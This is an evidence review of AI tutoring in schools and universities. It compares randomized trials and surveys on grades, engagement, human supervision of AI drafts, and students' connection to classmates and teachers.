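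Across all courses, the loss in grades was 0.29 SD, which is weaker evidence than the headline figure because it is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave only the headline figure of 0.37 SD for grades, but the abstract of a later version gives both. The later version also says that a tutor may "reduce" engagement with existing activities, instead of "displace" it, and its title refers to access to a tutor instead of tutoring. With these changes, the paper more closely describes what the trial tested.

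Bartanen also objects to calling the assistant a tutor, because it gave direct answers unless an instructor switched it to a mode that guides students towards them. Only two instructors ended the term with that mode on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply to the assistant as they configured and introduced it, not to tutors that offer more guidance. Turning the guiding mode on by default would probably not have changed the result much, though, because most students never saw a reply.

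The reported numbers of participants also differ, with no explanation. EDUCAUSE's *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think* (2026), a conference abstract by members of the team, mentions over 40 instructors and 3,000 students. These larger figures may count everyone the researchers recruited. But if instructors dropped out after learning which group they were in, the two remaining groups might not be comparable.

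The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that adding an optional chatbot to a course website does not raise grades, and much weaker evidence that it lowers them by a third of a standard deviation. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, a co-author of the paper, told Palmer that the study produced no clear findings. The university is holding off on a wider release of the chatbot.

### Why a tutor in Arizona seemed to do better

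Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied Goblins, a mathematics tutor, in Deer Valley, Arizona. Liu released both studies in October 2026, and *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares them. About 6,000 middle-school pupils had access to Goblins, and their teachers chose the problems. The tutor helped step by step in text, on a virtual whiteboard or aloud, through a cartoon avatar of the pupil's own teacher. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who solved fewer or none.

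| | Tennessee | Maryland | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Oreopoulos and Low | Liu and colleagues | Barshay |
| Learners | Pupils behind in mathematics | Undergraduates | Middle-school pupils |
| Place of the tutor | Beside exercises in a daily session | Optional, on the course website | Inside problems that teachers assigned |
| Use | Median pupil wrote in 17% of sessions with mistakes | About 15% ever used it | Half solved two or more problems a week |
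| Comparison | Randomly chosen grades | Randomly chosen instructors | Heavier and lighter users |
| Difference | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD, or −0.29 SD across all courses | +0.11 SD |

The last two rows matter most, and they may not really conflict. Pupils in Arizona who did more problems may have been more motivated, and might have scored higher without Goblins. In Tennessee, pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo also scored higher, but not once the researchers took their practice into account. The Arizona result could likewise disappear in a randomized trial.

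The difference in use needs less explanation, because it doesn't depend on test scores. Pupils used Goblins on problems their teachers had assigned, whereas students in Maryland had to think to open the assistant. Tennessee fits the same pattern, since pupils practised in compulsory sessions but seldom wrote to the tutor, which was optional. Liu thinks the spoken conversation also attracted pupils, particularly those learning English, since Goblins speaks Spanish and six other languages. That may be right, but no group in Arizona worked on the same problems without the voice for comparison. Even with assigned problems and a voice, only 6 percent of the pupils used Goblins for at least half an hour a week.

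Age alone is a poor explanation. Fischer and colleagues found that the AI tutor did not replace reading for university students in Berlin, but those students had one text and little else to do, while students in Maryland had a whole term in which they could skip parts of the course.

### Where the tutor sits in the week

Linking to a tutor from the course website is the easiest way to offer one, but it has the least evidence behind it. Students in Maryland who used a tutor offered this way mostly did so around exams, when a tutor can supply missing facts but has little time to help anyone practise. It is better to put the tutor inside work that students already have to do, so that few need to seek it out and it appears when they have a problem in front of them.

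Students can still ignore the chat window, as the Tennessee pupils did, so a teacher can make a short exchange with the tutor part of the task. For example, a statistics class might have six assigned problems every Tuesday. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor opens, the student writes one sentence about what they did, and a corrected answer earns most of the credit. The class then takes a short closed-book quiz on Friday. The NUMI trial gives some support for starting the tutor after a mistake. Nobody has tested giving credit for corrections together with such a tutor, so that suggestion is based on the pupil who saw no point in redoing a problem.

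The choice of problems may deserve as much attention as the chat. In the Taiwanese Python trial, students scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten exam when the software adjusted problems to their level, according to AEI's *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*. Almost all of the gain came from more time on task, more attempts and better exchanges with the tutor. A problem at the right difficulty gives a student a reason to ask for help. Adults can also raise engagement by prompting students to use a tutor, but Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* reports that this has not raised achievement.

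### What the tutor must not replace

Before introducing a tutor, a teacher should decide which activity to take time from. In Tennessee, Khan Academy replaced other remedial practice within the same session, and attendance was 94 percent in both groups. In Maryland nobody had to decide, so the time could come from any activity. The University of Maryland now tells its instructors to use the assistant to supplement, not replace, course materials, problem-solving, office hours, and meetings with staff and classmates.

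Quizzes, discussions and assignments are the most important parts of a course to keep when adding an AI tutor, because they make students produce something. Lecture notes matter less if the tutor explains the same content correctly. A teacher who adds a tutor should therefore set as many quizzes and discussions as before. If the tutor is meant to save time, it should do so by handling logistics, such as questions about deadlines.

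Links back to the course are useful but not enough. The assistant in Maryland gave citations and links to the relevant moment in a lecture, yet page views still fell. A chatbot can also contact students first. In *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues tested a chatbot without generative AI that sent messages to students in large undergraduate courses. Final grades rose, and students made more use of academic support such as tutoring. The chatbot could not write essays or solve problems, so students could not use it in place of the course. A generative tutor could send the same kind of messages, but whether they would have the same effect is unknown.

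If an official tutor does make all AI seem permitted, the teacher can say on the day it arrives which work students must do without any AI, and repeat this in the instructions for each assignment. This takes almost no effort, so little is lost if the tutor turns out not to have that effect.

Students can be more engaged without learning more. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes an economics course in which Christian Rojas encouraged one section of 29 students to use AI in a structured way. Those students were more engaged and confident than the other section but did no better in the exams. With one small section in each condition, the comparison could easily miss a modest gain.

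### Which log figures to watch

The share of students who have ever used the tutor, which was 96 percent in Tennessee, is a poor measure of engagement and the figure vendors can most easily make look good. An average can also mislead, because a few heavy users raise it. Pupils in Tennessee sent an average of 0.9 messages per exercise session, but the median was zero. The most useful figure is the share of sessions with a mistake in which the student wrote to the tutor, calculated for each student and then reported as a median. No study has established a healthy level, but a class near Tennessee's 17 percent is mostly ignoring its tutor.

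Teachers should count clicks on suggested prompts separately from typed messages, and read a sample of the typed ones to see how many contain a question or a reason. They should also compare the number of conversations with practice time. If practice grows and conversations don't, students are getting used to working without the tutor, which is a concern only if they are skipping their mistakes instead of correcting them.

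None of these figures would have shown the problem in Maryland, where most students never appeared in the tutor's logs. To spot withdrawal, a teacher needs the course records for every student, including those who never open the tutor. The best comparison is with the same instructor's previous class, because instructors differ in how much work they assign and how strictly they grade.

The share of activities students complete is a better measure of engagement than the number. Suppose an instructor set ten quizzes last year and students completed eight on average. This year the instructor sets six, and students complete five. The count has fallen by more than a third because there are fewer quizzes, but students have not withdrawn from the course, since their completion rate has risen from 80 to 83 percent.

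Teachers should look at page views and active days together with the completion rate. If page views fall but students complete as many quizzes and score as well on them, they are probably asking the tutor for things they used to look up, and nothing needs fixing. If completion falls too, the teacher should act before the exam, perhaps by bringing one of the neglected activities into class time. The teacher should also check these figures separately for first-generation students and those with weak earlier grades, since a class average can hide a group that has stopped taking part.

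## Dividing the work between teachers and AI

Building the AI tutor into assigned work gives students a reason to use it, but someone still has to make sure the sessions happen and decide who checks what the AI writes. A school can leave students alone with the AI, or give them someone who keeps them working but doesn't teach. It can also have a human tutor approve or edit each of the AI's messages, or have a teacher run the lesson and use the AI as a tool.

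### Pupils alone, and pupils with someone beside them

Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two randomized trials with 355 pupils in grades 1 to 5, most of them from poor families. Every pupil was scheduled for at least two 30-minute sessions a week on an AI reading platform, for 14 to 31 weeks. Some pupils worked alone, while others sat in groups of two to five with a human tutor, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The tutored sessions consisted of a ten-minute check-in, 15 minutes on the platform and then a short reflection. The tutors were after-school programme staff in one district and, in the other, middle-school students who did well in English and had a free period.

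Of the pupils working alone, 39 percent in the after-school district and 47 percent in the other never used the platform. Average use was 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week respectively, although the provider says benefits typically begin at about 30. The results section shows that these averages include pupils who never logged on, although the paper's abstract and The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* describe them as averages for users only. In the weeks when pupils logged on, they used the platform for 13 and 26 minutes. In most weeks they did not log on, so the main problem seems to have been getting sessions to happen.

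Having a human tutor increased practice by one minute a week in the after-school district, where the evidence of any effect was weak, and by 4.4 minutes in the other. Pupils with a tutor also read 71 percent more stories in the first district and 80 percent more in the second, but from a very low base. In the after-school district, the average rose from about one story every three and a half weeks to one every two weeks. Reading scores did not improve, but the extra practice totaled only 22 minutes in the after-school district and 98 in the other, too little to expect a gain. Since pupils with and without a tutor all had the platform, we cannot tell from these trials whether it teaches reading.

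The help took a lot of tutor time for what it achieved. If the after-school tutors had held every planned session, each would have spent about 22 hours with a group for each child to read 22 minutes more. The pupils who used the platform without a tutor tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education, so leaving children alone with it mostly served those who needed it least.

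Students can make gains when they work alone with an AI tutor. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports on a study of about 500 students in Ghana. Some of them used a phone for one hour a week during study hall to practise with Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, and they improved more than the others (effect size 0.36). The comparison group got no extra mathematics, so part of the gain may come from the additional hour. Older learners may also need less supervision. In *StudentBench* (2026), learners preparing for the GRE, an admission test for graduate school, gained as much from a text-based AI tutor as from a human tutor teaching one-to-one by video.

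### A human tutor who approves every message

The British trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* had human tutors check the AI's messages before pupils saw them. Google and Eedi, a mathematics platform, ran it for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, a group of 91 got a prewritten hint about that mistake and the other 74 got a chat. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor would write the messages or LearnLM would draft them for the tutor to check. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, had instructions to revise a draft until they were happy to send it as their own.

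They sent 74.4 percent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. Another 2 percent needed a change of only one or two characters, nearly always to an emoji.

| Share of pupils who then succeeded | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

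Supervised LearnLM clearly beat the hints and did at least as well as the tutors alone. On the next unit, its effect compared with the tutors could be anything from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 12.4. The test was a single multiple-choice question on the same day. Because the platform chose the type of help at random for each session, the trial cannot show what happens to a pupil who works with LearnLM for months.

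No pupils used LearnLM without a supervisor, so the trial does not show how much the checking added to learning. Tutors changed 926 drafts, five of them because of factual errors. The most common reason, in 44 percent of the edits, was pace. Tutors edited about one in nine of all drafts to stop LearnLM from slowing a pupil down. In one case, a pupil had the right answer and LearnLM drafted a request for an explanation of why it was right, but the tutor gave the reason instead.

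Another 20 percent of the edits changed the tone. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had already helped, but LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions. A second tutor said that LearnLM's heavy use of emojis came across as "a bit fake" and that pupils noticed.

### AI that advises the tutor

With Tutor CoPilot, an AI suggests three possible replies to a human tutor, who can pick one, edit it or ask for new ones before writing to the pupil. The pupil never sees the suggestions. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the system in online mathematics tutoring between March and May 2024. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* reports a sample of 783 tutors and 1,013 students, all from schools that receive federal money because many of their pupils are poor.

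Students whose tutors had an AI tool that gave them suggestions were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. Among students of lower-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* attributes the improvement to better teaching, since tutors with the tool were 10 points more likely to ask students to explain their thinking. These tutors also gave away the answer less often, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation, which puts the tool's cost at $20 per tutor per year. Tutors complained that some suggestions did not suit the student's grade.

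An inexperienced tutor may know the mathematics but not which question to ask next, which would explain why the tool helped weaker tutors most. The researchers had the tool suggest several replies, partly so that tutors would use their own knowledge of the student to choose one. Comparing the options may also keep tutors more alert than a single draft would, though a hurried tutor can still click the first one.

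The first version of the paper, *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), discloses that one of the researchers worked part-time for FEV Tutor, the company whose tutors took part. It also describes an early pilot in which tutors waited more than 30 seconds for a suggestion. That was too slow for a live chat, so the team had to speed up the tool before the trial.

### A teacher who runs the lesson

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomized trial in 12 schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, in late 2025. It covered 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in grades 7 and 8. The researchers asked half the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly periods for eight weeks. Guided Learning is a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks questions more often than it gives solutions. The other classes kept their usual lessons.

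Teachers prepared each lesson by setting its objectives, writing the first prompts for pupils to type, and drafting question openings for the chalkboard. In class, the teacher introduced the topic and put pupils in pairs at a shared device. One pupil typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions, and they swapped roles each lesson. The teacher walked around helping pairs that were stuck, then led a class discussion and summed up. Before the trial, teachers in both groups had a day of training.

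Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD more in mathematics than the others (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Their classes averaged about 15 hours with the tutor, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for, and 69 percent of pupils reached 12 hours. In the American reading trials, pupils also had scheduled time, but no teacher had built a lesson around the platform.

The pupils who started out strongest gained most. By Google's estimates, pupils who started one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, and those who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Google suspects that weak reading is one of the barriers for pupils who are behind, but the gain did not depend on pupils' reading test scores. Only grade 8 pupils benefited, gaining about 0.35 SD. Grade 7 pupils did slightly worse with Gemini than without it (−0.08 SD).

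Google has an interest in the result because the trial tested its product. Google DeepMind led the research collaboration, and Google's charity, Google.org, supported it with the Gates Foundation. Some safeguards limit the risk of bias. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and a partner organisation, Fab AI, led the evaluation. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The figures on how pupils used the tutor are less independent, because another Gemini model classified the conversations. It classified only 5 percent of the exchanges as pupils seeking solutions.

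Google's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), also makes the gain sound larger than it is by equating it with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That conversion implies that pupils in comparable countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a year, so each "year" represents a small gain. The announcement reports that stronger pupils gained most but omits the grade 7 result.

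The trial tested a whole way of teaching, with paired work, planned lessons and new devices as well as Gemini. Pupils were excited enough to rush to class, and some of that excitement may wear off. A comparison class with the same lesson plans and pair work but no AI would have shown how much Gemini contributed.

### Teachers with an AI assistant of their own

Teachers also use AI to prepare lessons, out of pupils' sight. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, randomly gave some teachers in a Turkish chain of middle and high schools an AI assistant and let the rest teach as usual. The experiment followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students for ten weeks in spring 2025, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*.

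Students whose teachers had the AI assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important, and their motivation fell by 0.11 SD. Average exam results did not change. But *Efficient ≠ Good*, Kirschner's critical commentary on AI in teaching, reports that among students of lower-performing teachers, exam scores fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD. The researchers identified these teachers by their students' earlier marks, so some may have been good teachers with weak classes.

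Kirschner adds that about two-thirds of the teachers' conversations with the assistant were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. The median conversation contained two prompts, which suggests that teachers usually accepted what it produced. Sungu suspects that strong teachers treat AI output as a first draft while weaker ones use it unchanged, and that ready-made material loses the teacher's "personal voice". The researchers did not watch lessons or analyse the materials, so both ideas are untested. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the experiment measured what this assistant added to the tools teachers already used.

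*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, the Stanford SCALE Initiative's review of research up to October 2025, is more favourable. It reports that teachers who prepared lessons with AI spent less time planning, with no loss of lesson quality. Both findings can be true if the lesson plans look just as good but students find the lessons duller.

It is harder to explain why Tutor CoPilot helped the students of weaker tutors most, while the Turkish assistant harmed the students of weaker teachers. The most likely reason is that the tutors and teachers asked the AI for different things. A tutor using CoPilot had a student's mistake on the screen and needed one good reply, and the student's answer would soon show whether it had worked. A teacher who asked for lecture notes got a finished product that went untested until the lesson. The two trials also differed in country, subject and how they ranked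 teachers, so this explanation is only a reasonable guess.

Teachers who had used AI heavily before the experiment became more pessimistic about its effect on learning, and those who had used it little became more optimistic. Schools should therefore be careful about judging an assistant by how teachers feel in the first few weeks.

### What the staff time buys

| Arrangement | Who leads | Who checks the AI | Staff time | Result |
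|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils alone (Robinson and colleagues) | Pupil and platform | Nobody | Little beyond scheduling | 2 to 5 minutes of use a week |
| Someone keeps pupils working (Robinson and colleagues) | Platform teaches, tutor encourages | Nobody | One tutor per 2 to 5 pupils | 1 to 4 more minutes, no reading gain |
| Tutor approves messages (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*) | AI drafts | Tutor, before sending | Slightly less than ordinary tutoring | At least as good as a tutor alone |
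| AI advises tutor (Wang and colleagues) | Tutor | Tutor, before sending | About the same as ordinary tutoring | 4 points more mastery |
| Teacher runs the lesson (Google) | Teacher | Teacher, walking around the class | Training, preparation, a helper in each school | 0.26 SD gain |

The British team estimates that supervising an AI would let one tutor serve modestly more pupils, not the many more that schools hope for. After the trial, six tutors handled chats with six colleagues who played pupils, and a new chat started every minute until the tutor could not cope. With LearnLM drafting, tutors managed 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3, but each chat took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9. Overall, a tutor could complete about 41 sessions an hour instead of 35, and the cost per session fell from about £1.00 to £0.86.

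The AI cost less than half a penny per session. Nearly all the remaining cost is the supervisor's wage, so a school can save a lot only by having supervisors read fewer messages. No trial has compared reading every message with reading some of them, so schools can only guess how much learning and safety they would lose.

In Sierra Leone, the class teacher was already in the room, so the extra work was in preparation and technical support. A local charity stationed one monitor at each school throughout the trial to charge devices, deal with faults and report cancelled lessons. A school that copies the lessons without anyone in that role may not get 15 hours of use.

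For young children and pupils who are behind, the first priority for staff should be making sure sessions happen, because checking the AI's messages doesn't help pupils who never read them. That probably doesn't require an adult for every few children, given how little the tutors added in the American trials. A teacher who starts the whole class together might do as much at a lower cost. Where a school already employs tutors, an AI adviser such as Tutor CoPilot is a cheap way to help the less experienced ones. Teachers can use an assistant for lesson materials if they rewrite what it gives them, but the rewriting takes up much of the time saved. Sungu told FutureEd that it's "not a time saver" in his own university teaching.

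### When a supervisor becomes a rubber stamp

A high approval rate doesn't show whether tutors read the drafts carefully. They might approve three-quarters of them because that many were good, or because they only glanced at them. The British tutors' many changes to pace suggest that they were reading. But they were experienced teachers in a seven-week trial, and they knew that researchers would examine their edits.

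The error rate of 0.1 percent is a minimum. After the trial, tutors reviewed only the messages they had edited, so the count of five factual errors leaves out any that a tutor approved without noticing. Some of the errors were also easy to miss. In one draft, the only mistake was a wrong number in a question about the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor corrected it by changing one character.

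A supervisor at full load has little time to find such mistakes. A typical session had about eight turns. Even if only half of them were LearnLM's, a supervisor handling 41 sessions an hour would have to approve a message every 22 seconds while following three or four conversations. With one error in about 720 messages, the supervisor would work more than four hours between errors, and few people stay alert that long when almost everything they read is right.

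LearnLM's instructions included a sample reply reminding rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person. This was true because a tutor read and sent every message, but it would no longer be true if tutors approved messages without reading them.

A school can test its supervisors the way it tests students, by planting errors. Each week, a coordinator can slip a few wrong drafts into the queue, either in practice chats or blocked from reaching students, and count how many the supervisors catch. The coordinator should also reread a random sample of the messages that supervisors approved unchanged, which the British audit did not do, and can check the logs for messages approved faster than anyone could have read them. If supervisors miss planted errors, the school should first reduce the number of chats each supervisor handles.

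The same check works for teachers who prepare lessons with AI. A head of department can compare a few of a teacher's worksheets with the AI's original output, then ask why the teacher kept a particular example and which mistake they expect students to make on it.

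## Keeping students connected to classmates and instructors

An AI tutor that works privately with one student can still affect how well that student knows classmates and teachers, because people often get to know each other by asking for help. A supervisor who reads every message can catch the tutor's mistakes, but won't learn from them whether students are talking to each other less.

### How asking for help connects people

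Suppose Priya can't get a loop in her programming homework to stop. She asks in the class's online chat, and Tom, who made the same mistake an hour earlier, tells her what to change. Priya now has someone to ask next time, and Tom has found he can explain something. Three classmates with the same problem read the exchange without posting. A week later, Tom asks Priya a question.

If Priya asks an AI tutor instead, she may fix the loop sooner, but she and Tom don't meet. The three classmates find nothing in the chat and ask the AI too. Fewer people then look at the chat, so the next student who posts there may get no reply. Even a student who never uses AI can lose contact with classmates this way.

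An AI tutor could also help some students connect with their instructors. Some shy students never ask for help, because it means admitting ignorance to someone who might think less of them. With a tutor, they could work out what they don't understand and practise explaining it without being judged, and then speak to the instructor. ASCD's *Bots for Belonging?* (2025), which draws on interviews with 27 students, describes some who used AI to rehearse before job fairs or to draft difficult feedback for a friend.

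A student who already has an answer from AI has less reason to talk to someone about coursework. Six computer science instructors in *To Police or to Guide* (2026) reported fewer visits to office hours. One said that more of the students who did come brought code they could not explain. This suggests that many students use AI to finish the work rather than to prepare a question.

### Help that used to come from classmates

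Hou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American research universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that help from other people now often came through AI. One student who had never used AI asked friends for a push in the right direction and got AI-generated code. Another put a friend's question into ChatGPT, passed on the reply and got warm thanks. "I'm like, 'I did nothing,'" she said. A third student said that those who admit to struggling are told to "just ChatGPT that instead". Hou and colleagues point out that students who get this response may hesitate to ask again.

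Eleven of the 17 students had noticed effects on their community, such as greater isolation. One said her classes still had channels on Discord, a group chat service, but hardly anyone wrote in them. Another stopped reading other students' questions on course forums once she used ChatGPT more. A fourth-year student on the board of an honour society saw less contact between beginners and experienced students, who can pass on advice that beginners would not know to ask for. One student still found help from friends more comforting, but no longer thought asking them was worth the effort when ChatGPT could solve the problem.

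Hou and colleagues call these accounts anecdotal. The students were volunteers describing changes from memory, and nobody counted how often they had asked for help before. *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (Ellis, Farghally and colleagues, 2026) reports six semesters of forum and office-hour records from a programming course at Virginia Tech. Forum posts fell from 2.0 per student in autumn 2023 to 0.7 in spring 2025, and office-hour visits fell from 4.7 per student in spring 2024 to 2.4 a year later. The course did not officially allow AI during those semesters, so the declines did not depend on the university introducing a tutor. The figures fit the students' accounts, but they cannot show that AI was the cause, or whether students were talking to each other elsewhere.

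Some evidence suggests that AI isn't displacing people as a source of help. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) surveyed computing students at several institutions, who ranked AI behind online search and friends as a source of help. High-school students ranked friends and classmates highest. A comparison with a 2023–24 survey of European university students suggests that the rise of AI as a source of help has levelled off. But students could still rank friends above AI while asking them for help less often than before.

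Some lost contact may also be harmless. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, about a quarter of the 25 instructors interviewed noticed changes in how students used human help. One got fewer emails about course logistics and fewer office-hour visits. A student was glad not to need office hours for "every single minuscule question". Exam scores rose and the researchers detected no change in engagement, but they did not measure belonging. An instructor might welcome fewer emails about deadlines, but a trivial question can be an easy way for a nervous student to start a conversation.

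Students may prefer AI because it is a better discussion partner than the classmate they get. In *A Quasi-experimental Study of Conversational AI-supported Engagement in Large CS Courses* (2025), students who discussed an article with ChatGPT found it more engaging than discussing one with a peer, and scored higher on a test. The peer discussions were rather short. A teacher who wants students to talk to each other therefore needs to give them a task that requires it.

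### Whether pupils feel less connected to teachers

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 online between June and August 2025, using a sample chosen and weighted to represent the country. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, report that 50 percent agreed that using AI in class makes them feel "as though I am less connected to my teacher", and 38 percent agreed that they would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they don't understand something.

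| Ways the student's school uses AI | Feel less connected to teacher | Would rather work with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few or none (0–1) | 46% | 25% |
| Some (2–3) | 48% | 38% |
| Many (4–6) | 56% | 52% |

The column on working with AI shows a much steeper rise. Pupils may come to prefer AI when their school uses it a lot, or pupils who like AI may notice more of its uses. In the column on connection, 46 percent of pupils who reported little or no AI use in class still agreed. Many of them were probably giving a general opinion about AI, since they had little classroom experience of it. The statement also names AI as the cause, and some people tend to agree with any statement they are shown. Asking pupils how often they had talked to their teacher that week, without mentioning AI, would give better evidence.

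Students with a disability plan were more likely than other students to say they felt less connected (57 percent compared with 46 percent). Schools that introduce an AI tutor to support these students should therefore check that it does not reduce their time with staff. In a companion survey of 806 teachers, more than half thought AI gave them more time to interact with students. Both views could be true if teachers save time on preparation but students spend more of the lesson on a screen. The survey covered many uses of AI, including grading, so it cannot show how AI tutors in particular affect these relationships.

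### Loneliness and the direction of cause

*When artificial intelligence substitutes humans in higher education* (Crawford et al., 2024) surveyed 387 university students once, within nine months of ChatGPT's public release. It adapted a standard questionnaire about support from friends and family to ask about support from ChatGPT. Students who felt more supported by AI felt less supported by people and were lonelier. The amount of AI use had no direct link to students' grades or their intention to leave university. The abstract nonetheless describes a net negative effect on achievement, which a single survey can't establish, and the discussion section describes the direction as unclear.

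Lonely students may turn to AI more than others do. Suppose AI has no effect on loneliness, and 30 of 100 students are lonely. If 18 of the lonely students and 14 of the other 70 use an AI tutor, then 56 percent of its users are lonely, compared with 18 percent of non-users. A survey would find a strong link even though the tutor had made nobody lonelier. *Academic self-perceptions and AI use among health professions students* argues that students who feel cut off from classmates and supervisors use AI as a substitute. Some students in ASCD's interviews also thought that their most isolated peers were the keenest users of AI companions.

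*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports three surveys of the same students, which can show which change came first. Students who felt more supported by AI in the second survey were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported by AI also predicted more social anxiety later, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Students with more support from people in their lives gained more from the AI and had less of the added risk. An unmeasured factor, such as a difficult term, could still have driven both the AI use and the loneliness.

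Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen first-semester student, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9 percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

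Sam did no better than the journal, so a friendly chatbot is a poor replacement for even a stranger. Sam also did no worse, which counts against the idea that chatting with AI in itself makes students lonely. The likelier harm is that time with AI replaces time with people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week experiment with 981 people. According to ASCD's summary, they became less lonely but also socialised less with real people. They all used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how they would have changed without one. Neither experiment involved a tutor.

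### Practices that protect contact

The Virginia Tech course changed its rules in autumn 2025. Students could use AI for programming assignments if they said how they used it. Supervised tests rose from 35 to 55 percent of the grade, and students could retake them. They saw their scores straight away, but had to come to office hours to go through their answers with an instructor or teaching assistant. Visits rose from 2.4 to 3.1 per student. Students' average rating of how much the instructor cared about them rose from 4.7 out of 6 the previous autumn to 5.3.

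There was no comparison group, and the required reviews could explain the entire rise in visits, since each student had two tests to review and visits rose by less than one per student. Visits for other reasons may have kept falling. The higher rating for caring may come from the retakes, or from instructors no longer reporting students for using AI. Still, reviewing a test gives students who would never ask for help an ordinary reason to meet the staff, so the practice is worth copying wherever there are enough staff.

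Another approach is to have AI answer questions on a shared forum. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) describes a university course in which AI replied to questions on the discussion forum and the instructor could endorse, edit, comment on or delete each reply. By late November 2025, 154 students had asked 569 questions, many just before deadlines. The instructor commented on 27.6 percent of the replies, usually to clarify an assumption or offer another line of reasoning. Unlike a private chat, a forum lets students see that others are stuck too. But if the AI always replies first, classmates have less reason to answer. A teacher could delay its reply by a few hours so that classmates can answer first, but students who ask just before a deadline would then get the AI's help too late.

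Pairs of pupils can also share an AI tutor, as they did in Google's Sierra Leone trial, but that trial did not compare pairs with pupils working alone.

Some large computing courses already have ways to keep students connected. Kanchi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Computing Instructors' Perceptions of Student Sense of Belonging*, interviewed nine instructors at four American public universities. One surveyed students every week, asking, for example, what had gone poorly in the course. Others had teaching assistants read students' reflections and flag anyone who seemed to be struggling, so the instructor could write to them. Instructors also formed study groups around shared interests, gave extra credit for coming to office hours, and held informal open hours with snacks. All nine said that class size limited what they could do. Teaching assistants can help instructors reach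 more students, but one instructor warned that they can also make students feel unwelcome, whatever the instructor says.

The Center for Assessment's *Preserving the Human Connection in the Age of GenAI in Schools* (2025) likewise recommends short check-ins on belonging and connection. Check-ins can only help identify students who feel alone, so someone must have time to respond. Two of Kanchi's instructors also doubted that students answer such questions openly.

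| Practice | Evidence so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daily texts between randomly paired first-year students (UBC) | Randomized trial, two weeks | Less loneliness |
| Reviewing tests in person (Ellis and colleagues) | One course, before and after | More visits, higher ratings for caring |
| AI replies on a forum, with an instructor (*AI Meets Mathematics Education*) | One course, use only | Effect on belonging unknown |
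| Pairs sharing a tutor (Google) | Part of a larger trial | Effect of pairing unknown |
| Check-ins and follow-up (Kanchi and colleagues) | Instructors' accounts | Effect unknown |
| Using AI to prepare to ask a person (*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*) | Proposal only | Effect unknown |

Pairing new students has the strongest evidence and costs little. A teacher could adapt it to a course by giving each pair one small question a day to discuss by text, though the trial did not test coursework. An AI tutor could also help a student who has been stuck for a while write a two-sentence question, and suggest taking it to a classmate or to office hours.

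### Signs that students are losing contact

Total posts can mislead when class sizes change. The Virginia Tech forum had 334 posts in both spring and autumn 2025, but enrolment fell from 480 to 442, so posts per student rose slightly. Averages can hide how few people take part. On the mathematics forum, students who posted asked 3.7 questions on average, but one asked 43. Counting how many students ask a question and how many answer a classmate's is more useful. If the first number holds steady while the second falls, students are still getting help but fewer are helping their classmates.

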